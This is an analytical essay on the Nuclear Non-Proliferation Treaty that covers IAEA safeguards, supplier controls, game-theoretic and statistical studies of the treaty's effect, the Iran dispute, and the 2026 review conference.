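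Power stations are much easier to check because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. The most common type, the light-water reactor, also has to shut down before anyone can remove fuel. The IAEA inspects more than 200 of these reactors. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, writes in Squassoni (2021), *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, that the IAEA has never concluded that a state diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make a bomb.

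### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Stocktaking can show that something is missing from a declared plant, but it cannot find an undeclared one. Iraq exploited this gap after Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, in 1981. Saddam Hussein then started a secret programme. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) reports that it employed seven thousand people and stayed hidden for most of a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that some of the secret work had gone on next to buildings they had been visiting.

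In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens what inspectors can see. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs from surfaces. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that can reveal how far a plant enriched it, even after the plant has been cleaned. Inspectors can therefore look for evidence of a hidden programme as well as for missing material.

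The protocol is voluntary, and some states with nuclear ambitions have refused it. The United States and its allies mostly require buyers of their nuclear technology to accept it, but Gibbons sees little evidence that Russia and China do the same. Egypt, for example, has arranged Russian and Chinese help with its first power station while refusing the protocol. A buyer can avoid strict inspections if one capable seller does not require them.

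### The suppliers' agreements

Article III also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. The wording left exporters to decide which equipment qualified. In 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published it in 1974. Specialists call it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

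That May, India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium with a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never signed the NPT, so it had not broken it. The list also could not bind France, an important exporter that had not signed the treaty either. In 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on wider rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its guidelines asked exporters to be especially careful with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

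The group's members soon wanted different things, as members of cartels usually do. The United States, Canada and Australia dominated the supply of uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to build plants for foreign customers. The members did not meet for thirteen years, Verdier writes, and the list of controlled items fell behind the technology. They resumed meeting after the discoveries in Iraq, and in 1992 they added thousands of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. They also agreed not to make new nuclear sales to any state that the treaty did not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

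Verdier estimates that countries ratified the NPT at half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, after accounting for their security and wealth. He attributes the fall to weak supplier controls and weak inspections, reasoning that states gave up less by staying out of the treaty while suppliers were divided. This is plausible, but the period ended just as the Soviet Union collapsed, and his method cannot cleanly separate the effect of weak controls and inspections from the effect of the collapse.

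The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade. In 2008 the United States pressed the group into making an exception. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection, but it kept its nuclear weapons and did not open its military reactors. Supporters thought some inspection of a country that would keep its nuclear weapons anyway was better than none, and Gibbons argues that the regime will lose legitimacy if it has no place for a country of India's size. But the exception gave India a benefit that the treaty had offered to states in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. India is still not a member of the group.

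States also got around controls on sales through espionage, help from friendly governments and illicit trade. Most notably, a scientist working for Pakistan stole enrichment know-how from a Dutch project, and his network later sold it abroad.

### Guarantees, threats and side deals

The treaty's general terms were enough for countries that had little use for a bomb, but others needed security guarantees or pressure. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it had American protection through NATO, Verdier notes, while neutral Sweden kept its own programme until 1972. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, but the sale collapsed after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. Rivals sometimes cooperated too. In the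 late 1970s, Gibbons recounts, the Soviet Union spotted South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test at the Vastrap desert site and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop.

Verdier uses a model to explain why a single treaty would not have been enough. Two rival states each consider building a bomb at a cost *c*. A state gains *z* if only it has a bomb and loses *z* if only its rival does. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each loses *c*. When *z* is larger than *c*, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built.

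The nuclear powers can change this in three ways. They can offer a reward *a* for joining a treaty, threaten a penalty *d* for staying out, and threaten a penalty *s* for joining and then cheating. Inspectors miss a cheat with probability *q*. The smallest incentives that make both states join and comply are:

- *a* = *z* − *c* − *d*
- *s* = *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) + *d*

Suppose a bomb costs 4 and gives an advantage worth 10, the penalty for staying out of the treaty is 2, and inspectors miss half of all cheats. The reward for joining must then be 4 and the penalty for cheating 8. If inspectors miss only a quarter of cheats, the penalty for cheating can fall to 4, so better inspections can substitute for harsher punishment.

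In the model, raising the penalty for staying out from 2 to 3 cuts the necessary reward to 3 but raises the necessary penalty for cheating from 8 to 9. Verdier argues that this happens because pressure brings in states that would rather have stayed out, and these have the most reason to cheat. Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all joined the treaty and later cheated, which fits this part of the model.

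The model also explains why the nuclear powers would combine a treaty with private deals. A treaty gives every member the same terms, so some states get more than they needed to join. Suppose ten states need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each negotiation costs 3. A single treaty that gives every state 10 costs 103, while ten separate deals cost 85. A treaty that gives the three easiest states 3 each, with separate deals for the other seven, costs 82. If winning over a state costs more than its membership is worth, the nuclear powers do best to leave it out and punish it.

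To test this, Verdier studied when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. In any given year, a country with a long-standing rival was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower made ratification 71 per cent more likely. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. However, the results on guarantees and rivalry appeared only after he allowed for the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries whose members were unusually reluctant to sign. He admits he has no ready explanation for that. The test also covers only who joined and when, not whether joining stopped anyone from building a bomb.

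Sanctions are hard to judge for a related reason. If a government gives up its nuclear plans because it expects punishment, nobody imposes the sanctions, and the records show only the cases in which the threat failed. The United States never had to cut off South Korea's reactor, for example, so a count of sanctions imposed would leave out one of the clearest successes. In a discussion hosted by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, reviewers credited Nicholas Miller with taking this problem into account in his book on American nonproliferation policy.

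### How much difference the treaty made

The most popular evidence for the treaty is that nine states have nuclear weapons today, while forecasts in the 1960s predicted 20 to 25. John F. Kennedy gave such a warning in 1963, but his own Defense Department expected fewer. In February of that year, it forecast eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, according to Squassoni and Jennifer Knox. Five years before the treaty existed, the department already thought that cost, lack of military need and international disapproval would hold other countries back. Today's total is three below its forecast.

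Later forecasts were also too gloomy. After India's test, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, but only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did so, according to the history website Bunk. More than 30 states have explored the option, Gibbons and Herzog (2022) write in *Durable Institution Under Fire?* Most of them stopped, and the question is how many did so because of the treaty.

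No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. This is an achievement for inspectors, but a limited one, because North Korea broke the rules as a member and left before it tested a bomb.

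Statistical studies disagree about whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Of 13 studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most obvious difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is that countries chose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb loses nothing by signing, so members would have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

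In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from the circumstances that lead countries to join it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its circumstances, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those risks stayed the same every year, about half of non-members would start a programme within a decade, against about 11 per cent of members.

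The matching can only use what researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so some of the difference may still reflect which states chose to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced weapons programmes, but the true effect could be a good deal smaller than a factor of six. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began or ended, so changing a handful of dates can alter the results.

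The objection also does not account for changes of government. A leader who wants a bomb may inherit a treaty membership that an earlier leader accepted without hesitation, and can then leave only by publicly expelling inspectors. The treaty then constrains a country that had no interest in nuclear weapons when it signed.

Kaplow (2022) also concludes that the treaty slowed proliferation, using government documents as well as statistics. Jeffrey Knopf's review of the book notes two other findings, that enforcement against violators was inconsistent and that the treaty encouraged latency. The Rising Powers Initiative published the abstract of another study, which found that the regime discourages countries from starting a programme but makes those that have one less likely to give it up. Perhaps the countries that start despite the treaty are the most determined.

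### Iran and the limits of enforcement

The treaty names no penalty for breaking it. If inspectors find a serious violation, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response. Iran has tested this arrangement for more than twenty years. An exile group exposed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the board reported Iran to the Council in 2006. Several rounds of sanctions followed. Gibbons argues that Barack Obama could rally so many countries behind the sanctions partly because of American power and partly because they believed Iran was breaking a shared rule.

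Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted the Additional Protocol, far more than the NPT required. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, which has no convincing civilian purpose in Iran. Gibbons had warned that if the deal collapsed, future ones would be harder to reach because governments would doubt that they would last.

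On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By then, inspectors had not checked Iran's most dangerous material for more than eight months.

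The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first attacks began. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Supporters of the strikes can reasonably say that Iran had come too close to a bomb for inspections alone to be reassuring, and that the bombing wrecked much of its capacity to enrich. But the bombing also interrupted the inspectors' accounting, which can show what is missing only if they know how much there was at the start and what has moved since. To resume it, they would have to find and measure the stockpile again, and until then a significant quantity could disappear unrecorded.

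## Whether the two nuclear regimes depended on each other

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. At the signing ceremony in Washington, Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon begin talks on limiting their strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. They led to SALT I and the ABM Treaty in May 1972, so the two governments accepted the first limits on their own arsenals within four years of asking other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

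The timing of the NPT and the US-Soviet arms talks has more than one possible explanation. The prospect of talks may have persuaded other countries to sign the NPT, and the talks may have become easier because fewer countries would get the bomb. Or both agreements may have come from the same wish in Washington and Moscow to calm the Cold War, without either doing much for the other. The answer matters now that New START has expired while the NPT remains in force. If the restraint of states without nuclear weapons depends on limits for those that have them, the NPT should weaken in the coming years.

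### What Article VI promises

In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts of the NPT that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Governments without nuclear weapons complained that they would be making a binding promise in exchange for a statement of hopes. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate but left out most of these measures.

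Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for "general and complete disarmament", which would abolish national armies as well. The article sets no deadline or numerical targets, and a government can comply even if the negotiations fail.

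Stephen Rademaker, a former American assistant secretary of state, relied on this wording at a 2012 congressional hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013). He argued that the United States had more than complied by negotiating one arms treaty after another, and that the duty to give up the last weapons depended on a general disarmament treaty that nobody expected to see. He also cited a 1969 memo in which Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House national security staff, assured Henry Kissinger that Article VI was mainly an exhortation ("essentially hortatory") and presented no problems.

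Thomas Graham, who had led the American campaign to extend the treaty, told the same hearing that the wording was vague but the history was clear. He said other countries had accepted a permanently inferior military position in return for disarmament and peaceful cooperation, and that they had most wanted a ban on nuclear tests. The International Court of Justice read the article more strictly than Rademaker did. In a nonbinding advisory opinion in 1996, its judges agreed unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them.

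The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term was meant to partly make up for the weak wording of Article VI, its disarmament clause. Both superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but too many governments refused (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025, *A subtle call to greatness*). Switzerland argued that it could not commit itself permanently without firm guarantees that the nuclear powers were disarming.

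### Walker's single nuclear order

According to the linkage argument, limits on existing arsenals make other states more willing to support nonproliferation. William Walker, a British scholar of international relations, developed one of its most ambitious versions. He describes a single nuclear order made of two systems. In the "managed system of deterrence", the recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons to prevent war, under rules that made their behaviour more predictable. In the "managed system of abstinence", other states gave up the right to the bomb in return for security, economic and other benefits. SALT I and the ABM Treaty are part of the first system, and the NPT and its inspections are part of the second.

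On this account, each system needed the other. Many states could do without a bomb only because they trusted the superpowers to avoid a nuclear war and, in some cases, because one superpower had promised to protect them. The superpowers could manage a balance between two arsenals much more easily than one among ten. Walker also thought that other states would not tolerate a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, so the order needed a credible promise that the division would eventually end.

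In *Building a Nuclear Order*, a review of Walker's 2011 book for the Arms Control Association, Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the American think tank the Stimson Center, compared the two systems to the main gearboxes of a machine that governments assembled in four years, "albeit in wobbly fashion". Both ran into trouble almost at once. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both superpowers stepped up their modernisation programmes right after signing SALT I. But neither system broke down, and governments later repaired both. Reagan and Gorbachev reversed the arms race, and the discoveries in Iraq led to stronger inspections.

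The two regimes were less tightly connected than the parts of a machine, which stop when the gear driving them breaks. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Krepon points out, American and Russian reductions continued, and so did the NPT. The regimes belonged to one order in the sense that the same governments built and repaired them. Walker's argument requires a closer connection, because his remedy for a weakening NPT is a renewed commitment to abolishing nuclear weapons, which would work only if states without them base their own choices on that commitment.

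A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, makes a similar argument about the present. It predicts that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China would push states that have forgone nuclear weapons towards getting them, and says that nonproliferation has a better chance when the three work together. These claims are separate, because great powers can cooperate against new nuclear states while keeping enormous arsenals, as the superpowers did for much of the Cold War.

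### Collusion between the superpowers

In 2015, the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made that cooperation the centre of their explanation of the NPT. They used a game-theoretic model to argue that the treaty worked only because it was both a grand bargain and a cartel. In the bargain, most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for technology and the promise of disarmament. In the cartel, the superpowers forced their rules on everyone else. Scholars had usually described the treaty as one or the other.

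In a simplified example with invented numbers, each superpower has one ally that wants a bomb. If the ally gets one, the rival superpower's payoff falls by 3. Stopping the ally lowers its patron's payoff by 1, through aid or bad feeling. In the 1950s, an ally's bomb is worth 4 to its patron because it helps hold back the other side. By the late 1960s, it is worth only 1 because nuclear allies have proved disobedient.

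| | Both superpowers let their allies build | Both stop them | One stops its ally, the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally's bomb is worth 4 to its patron | +1 each | −1 each | −4 for the one that acts, +4 for the other |
| An ally's bomb is worth 1 to its patron | −2 each | −1 each | −4 for the one that acts, +1 for the other |

In the 1950s neither superpower wanted a nonproliferation deal, because each did better by letting its allies build nuclear weapons. Once an ally's bomb became less valuable, both preferred to stop their allies from building. But each would have done better still if only its rival enforced the rule, so neither would press its own allies without some assurance that the other was doing the same. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers had to share the burden of enforcement and keep each other from cheating, and did so privately and to the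 disadvantage of other states.

The model also explains why the cartel needed willing members. A superpower has only so many troops to promise and reactors to withhold, so it can coerce a few states but not dozens. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to forgo the bomb if their neighbours did too. Pressure on the handful that still wanted one reassured the rest. In this account, the superpowers must keep working together but need not reduce their own arsenals.

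As evidence, Coe and Vaynman document joint superpower pressure on other states to accept the NPT. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when a state refused to join or broke the treaty's rules, and the reactions supported the theory's predictions. Neither superpower tended to help or shelter a state that the other was trying to stop. The Soviet tip-off about South Africa's test site fits this finding well. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, because in their theory most states comply willingly and the great powers police the rest, which leaves few able to acquire nuclear weapons.

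Historians were less sure about the cause. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced four responses to this and related work. Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian, doubted that trouble with France and China had brought the superpowers together. He thought the Soviet Union had worried mainly about a West German bomb, and that Washington changed its mind once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. Before then, the United States could accept sharing control of some nuclear weapons with its European allies. After the crises over Berlin and Cuba, it wanted as few countries as possible to be able to use them.

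If Nuti is right, the NPT in 1968 and SALT I in 1972 had a common cause, and neither produced the other. The growth of the Soviet arsenal gave Washington a reason to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and it gave Moscow the equality it wanted before it would accept limits. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the one based on disobedient allies. The two are compatible, since a disobedient ally is more dangerous when its war could destroy its patron.

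Nuti also objected that collusion was intermittent. Soviet diplomats resented India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968 because they feared that West Germany would copy it. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China, so Moscow did not criticise the test. The United States treated Pakistan similarly. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would set the matter aside for the time being. Hal Brands, an American historian, found Coe and Vaynman more convincing than Nuti did, but he cited Brown's remark to show how other aims could displace nonproliferation.

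Another respondent, the political scientist Julia Macdonald, asked what would happen without two superpowers, and whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union had. For the years when the United States was the only superpower, Craig and colleagues argue that the Soviet collapse made nonproliferation easier, because a state that resisted American pressure could no longer turn to Moscow for protection. They add that, as far as anyone knows, no state has started a nuclear weapons programme since the Cold War ended, though Syria's suspected reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, may be an exception. Perhaps collusion was necessary only while no single power could prevent proliferation alone. If so, it is becoming necessary again, because Russia and China can now protect a state from American pressure.

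### Whether the size of an arsenal matters

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, tested the linkage argument in a paper that the House Armed Services Committee printed with its 2012 hearing. He used statistical models to estimate whether the number of American warheads in each year, which rose from 6 in 1945 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, affected the chance that another country would explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. The models allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government.

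He found no relationship. The result held when, instead of the size of the stockpile, he used its yearly change, whether the United States was cutting it, or the combined arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. The size of the American arsenal also had no apparent effect on whether other countries sold sensitive nuclear technology or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. Rivalry and industrial capacity did make a bomb programme more likely.

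Some opponents of disarmament go further and say that American cuts would encourage proliferation, because allies that doubted American protection would build their own bombs. Rademaker called the American arsenal the most powerful nonproliferation tool the country has. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution also testified that most of the thirty or so countries able to build a bomb are close American allies that have chosen not to. She worried that a cut to 300 deployed weapons, which some officials were considering, would tempt other countries to try to match the United States.

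Kroenig's paper supports this argument little more than it supports linkage. Four American allies pursued the bomb: France, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil. The American stockpile averaged 19,167 warheads when they started, slightly more than the 17,920 in the years when allies did not start. The stockpile was much smaller, at 10,720 on average, when Britain and France acquired the bomb, but Kroenig rightly draws no conclusion from two cases.

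His method limits what either side can conclude from the results. Every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so his thousands of observations contain only 56 values for its size, one for each year. The arsenal grew steadily for two decades and then shrank, as did many other things during the Cold War, so only a large and prompt effect would stand out. The study is good evidence that governments do not follow American warhead counts closely, but weaker evidence that they ignore what the nuclear powers do.

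Christopher Ford, who represented the United States at NPT meetings under George W. Bush, disputed what he called the "credibility thesis", the idea that Washington would get more help against proliferation if it were more credible on disarmament. He argued that the United States had already dismantled most of its Cold War stockpile and had received little extra help in return. On this view, governments that complain about Article VI mostly want an excuse for decisions they made for other reasons.

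### How Knopf sorted the claims

Jeffrey Knopf, a nonproliferation specialist, thought that both sides had treated the answer as self-evident. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), he listed every argument he could find for and against a link and grouped them under five kinds of cause: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He summarised the result in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013). Most of the disagreement comes down to four claims.

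| Claim | How it would work | A case that people cite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link | A nuclear power's weapons make another state want its own | India, whose leaders pointed to China's bomb |
| Indirect link | States that feel cheated over disarmament refuse to help strengthen or enforce the rules | Brazil, which has refused the Additional Protocol |
| No link | Regional rivals, prestige or politics at home decide the matter | Pakistan, which wanted a bomb because of India |
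| Reverse link | Cuts weaken the guarantees that keep allies from building | Britain and France, which built bombs despite American protection |

Kroenig's data mainly address the direct and reverse claims. Knopf thought the indirect link was the most likely, because people often react strongly to unfair treatment even when doing so is against their own interests. States that had not kept the old bargain were asking governments without nuclear weapons for new concessions, such as tougher inspections and limits on enrichment. Some of those governments might refuse to cooperate even though they did not want another country to get nuclear weapons.

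Brazil shows how hard it is to test whether the two regimes depended on each other. In its 2008 defence strategy, the government said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, as Knopf would predict. But Brazil also has its own enrichment technology and a plan for nuclear-powered submarines, and it may not want inspectors to look too closely at either. Ford would call the complaint about disarmament a pretext, though it could be both sincere and convenient.

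Knopf also disputed the evidence from past cuts. Governments without nuclear weapons, he argued, care less about warhead totals than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons permanently. A country could halve its stockpile and still appear determined to keep the rest. He thought the most valuable signal would be American ratification of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Senate had rejected in 1999. On the reverse link, his research on security guarantees suggested that allies judge a guarantee less by the size of the arsenal than by their relationship with Washington, the extent of military cooperation and how often the two governments consult.

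He concluded that a commitment to disarmament would tend to strengthen support for nonproliferation, but that the effect was "likely to be modest". The weakest step in his reasoning is the inference that a link probably exists in some cases because no objection to it is universally valid. It follows only that a link could exist. India is also a poor example for supporters of disarmament, because it objected to China having nuclear weapons at all, and a moderate Chinese reduction would not have helped. Even so, his distinction between wanting a bomb and refusing to help stop others from getting one makes the record much easier to understand.

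### The record

Scheinman, who would like the two goals to support each other, concedes that the evidence tying disarmament steps to particular nonproliferation results is "thin". Some of the best evidence comes from the NPT's review conferences, where members meet every five years or so to judge how well the treaty is working. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block the final document. There have been eleven conferences, and each can be compared with the state of US-Soviet or US-Russian arms control at the time.

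| Conference | Arsenal limits at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | SALT I in force, outline of SALT II agreed | Agreed document |
| 1980 | SALT II signed but shelved | None, after a dispute over disarmament |
| 1985 | No new agreement since 1979 | Agreed document |
| 1990 | INF missiles on their way to destruction, START I close | None, after a dispute over a test ban |
| 1995 | START I in force | NPT extended indefinitely |
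| 2000 | START II newly ratified by Russia | 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | ABM Treaty abandoned | None |
| 2010 | New START signed the month before | 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | New START in force | None, after a dispute over the Middle East |
| 2022 | New START in force but without inspections | None, after a dispute over Ukraine |
| 2026 | New START expired three months before | None, after disputes over Iran and other matters |

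Seven of the eleven review conferences roughly fit the linkage argument, in that they reached agreement when arms control was going well or failed when it was going badly. The exceptions are 1985, 1990 and 2015, and 2022 could count either way. This is weak evidence, since coin flips would match at least seven of the eleven more than a quarter of the time. The disputes at the conferences are a better guide to whether the regimes were linked than this count.

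In 1980 and 1990, governments blocked agreement because they were unhappy with progress on disarmament. Their grievance was sincere enough to act on, but neither failure led any state to leave the treaty or seek a bomb.

The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case for the view that states accepted nonproliferation in return for disarmament. Many governments wanted to make the treaty's future depend on progress towards abolition. American officials noticed that only 84 of 140 members had attended the 1990 review conference, and that an extension would need a majority of all members. They pushed for high attendance, expecting most of the absentees to support them, and got the 1995 conference moved from Geneva to New York. The opposition split, and the treaty became permanent without a vote.

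In return, the nuclear powers accepted a declaration of principles that called for a test ban, a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The conference also strengthened the review process and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, described the extension as a shared commitment to a world without nuclear weapons. Craig and colleagues call the package a face-saving exercise, since none of it was binding. Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who led the campaign for disarmament, thought his side had lost.

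Supporters of linkage can answer that the conference took place a few months after START I came into force, while the superpowers were dismantling thousands of weapons, and that the extension might have failed in a year with less progress on disarmament. They may be right, but the United States relied on pressure when it could have won votes by agreeing to firmer disarmament commitments. It evidently judged, correctly, that it could secure the extension without conceding much.

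Deep cuts did not stop the most determined programmes either. Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, after the superpowers had begun to dismantle their stockpiles. In Kroenig's data, Pakistan's interest began in 1972 and North Korea's in 1965, long before the cuts, and both governments were worried mainly about their neighbours or American conventional forces. American tolerance of Pakistan in the 1980s mattered more than the number of American warheads. This is evidence against the direct link between arms cuts and nonproliferation, and fairly good evidence for Coe and Vaynman, who would expect programmes to survive where superpower rivalry protected them.

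The end of the ABM Treaty tested the other half of the argument, that the nonproliferation regime suffers when arsenal limits collapse. In 2000, governments had agreed on 13 steps, one of which was to preserve and strengthen that treaty. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal nineteen months later, and his administration declined to reaffirm the steps at the 2005 NPT review conference, which broke up after weeks of argument about its agenda. This did diplomatic damage, but work against proliferation continued over the same years. The United States started an initiative in 2003 to intercept illicit shipments at sea, and in 2004 the Security Council obliged every state to adopt controls against the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea left the NPT seven months after the ABM Treaty ended, but it had been in breach for a decade.

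Events in 2010 came closest to an experiment. Barack Obama had promised to work for a world without nuclear weapons, and he and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April. The review conference opened the next month and adopted a 64-point plan, the first agreed document in ten years. In June the Security Council voted on new sanctions against Iran. Russia and China supported them, but Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a compromise with Tehran and wanted to give it a chance, voted against. None of the three earlier sanctions resolutions had drawn a vote against. Rademaker told the 2012 hearing that he saw no sign that Obama's disarmament policy had produced more cooperation against proliferators, and he could point to cases in which Washington got less.

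The improvement in 2010 may have come more from better relations with Russia than from gratitude among states without nuclear weapons. Washington would have needed Moscow's help to pass sanctions regardless of Brazil's view of Article VI. If so, New START mattered to nonproliferation mostly as a sign that the United States and Russia were willing to work together, which fits an explanation based on collusion between nuclear powers at least as well as one based on fairness.

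The next two conferences failed even though New START was in force. In 2015 the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia would not accept references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) attributes both failures to growing divisions over both disarmament and regional security.

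### The 2026 review conference

The eleventh NPT review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, after New START had expired and soon after the United States and Israel had bombed Iran. On the first day, delegates argued about whether Iran should be one of the 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role. Four weeks later the conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that he would not put the eight-page final draft to a decision because he knew there was no consensus.

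The draft weakened as the delegates negotiated. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an early version directly called on the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a successor to New START, but the last version did not. The delegates also removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and concern about North Korea's programme, but kept warnings about growing arsenals, new nuclear tests and attacks on nuclear sites. The text therefore lost its sharpest points on both disarmament and proliferation, probably because each offended a government that could block it.

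The remaining sentence on Iran declared that the country "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA safeguards. Viet said that the paragraph on Iran was an important reason for the failure but that other sections had also caused problems.

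Analysts disagreed about how much the quarrel over Iran explained the failure of the 11th NPT Review Conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, saw a third consecutive deadlock over a single regional issue and concluded that the conferences should stop concentrating on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks, and noted that Russia alone had blocked agreement in 2022, whereas several countries were ready to do so this time. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment attributed the repeated failures to discord among Russia, the United States and China, and described the treaty as "not broken, but bent".

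Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) found the same divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. Viet had called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime, but no member had left the treaty by then. Any damage is more likely to appear when inspectors need wider powers or the Security Council needs votes, and a single conference is poor evidence of whether it will.

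Goodman's and Panda's explanations lead to different expectations. If regional quarrels caused the failures, a settlement with Iran might allow the next conference to succeed even without a new arms treaty. If rivalry between the great powers caused them, the NPT will remain in trouble until those powers come to terms, though a warhead treaty would be only one way to do so.

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

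Critics of the NPT object to its division of states into two classes as well as to the slow pace of disarmament. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid". He argued that nobody had explained why nuclear weapons would be bad for India if they kept the five recognised powers safe. Krepon's review takes up a similar phrase, "institutionalized injustice", for an arrangement that no order could recognise for ever. Craig and colleagues conclude that the United States chose in 1995 to entrench a discriminatory system because each new nuclear state would reduce American power.

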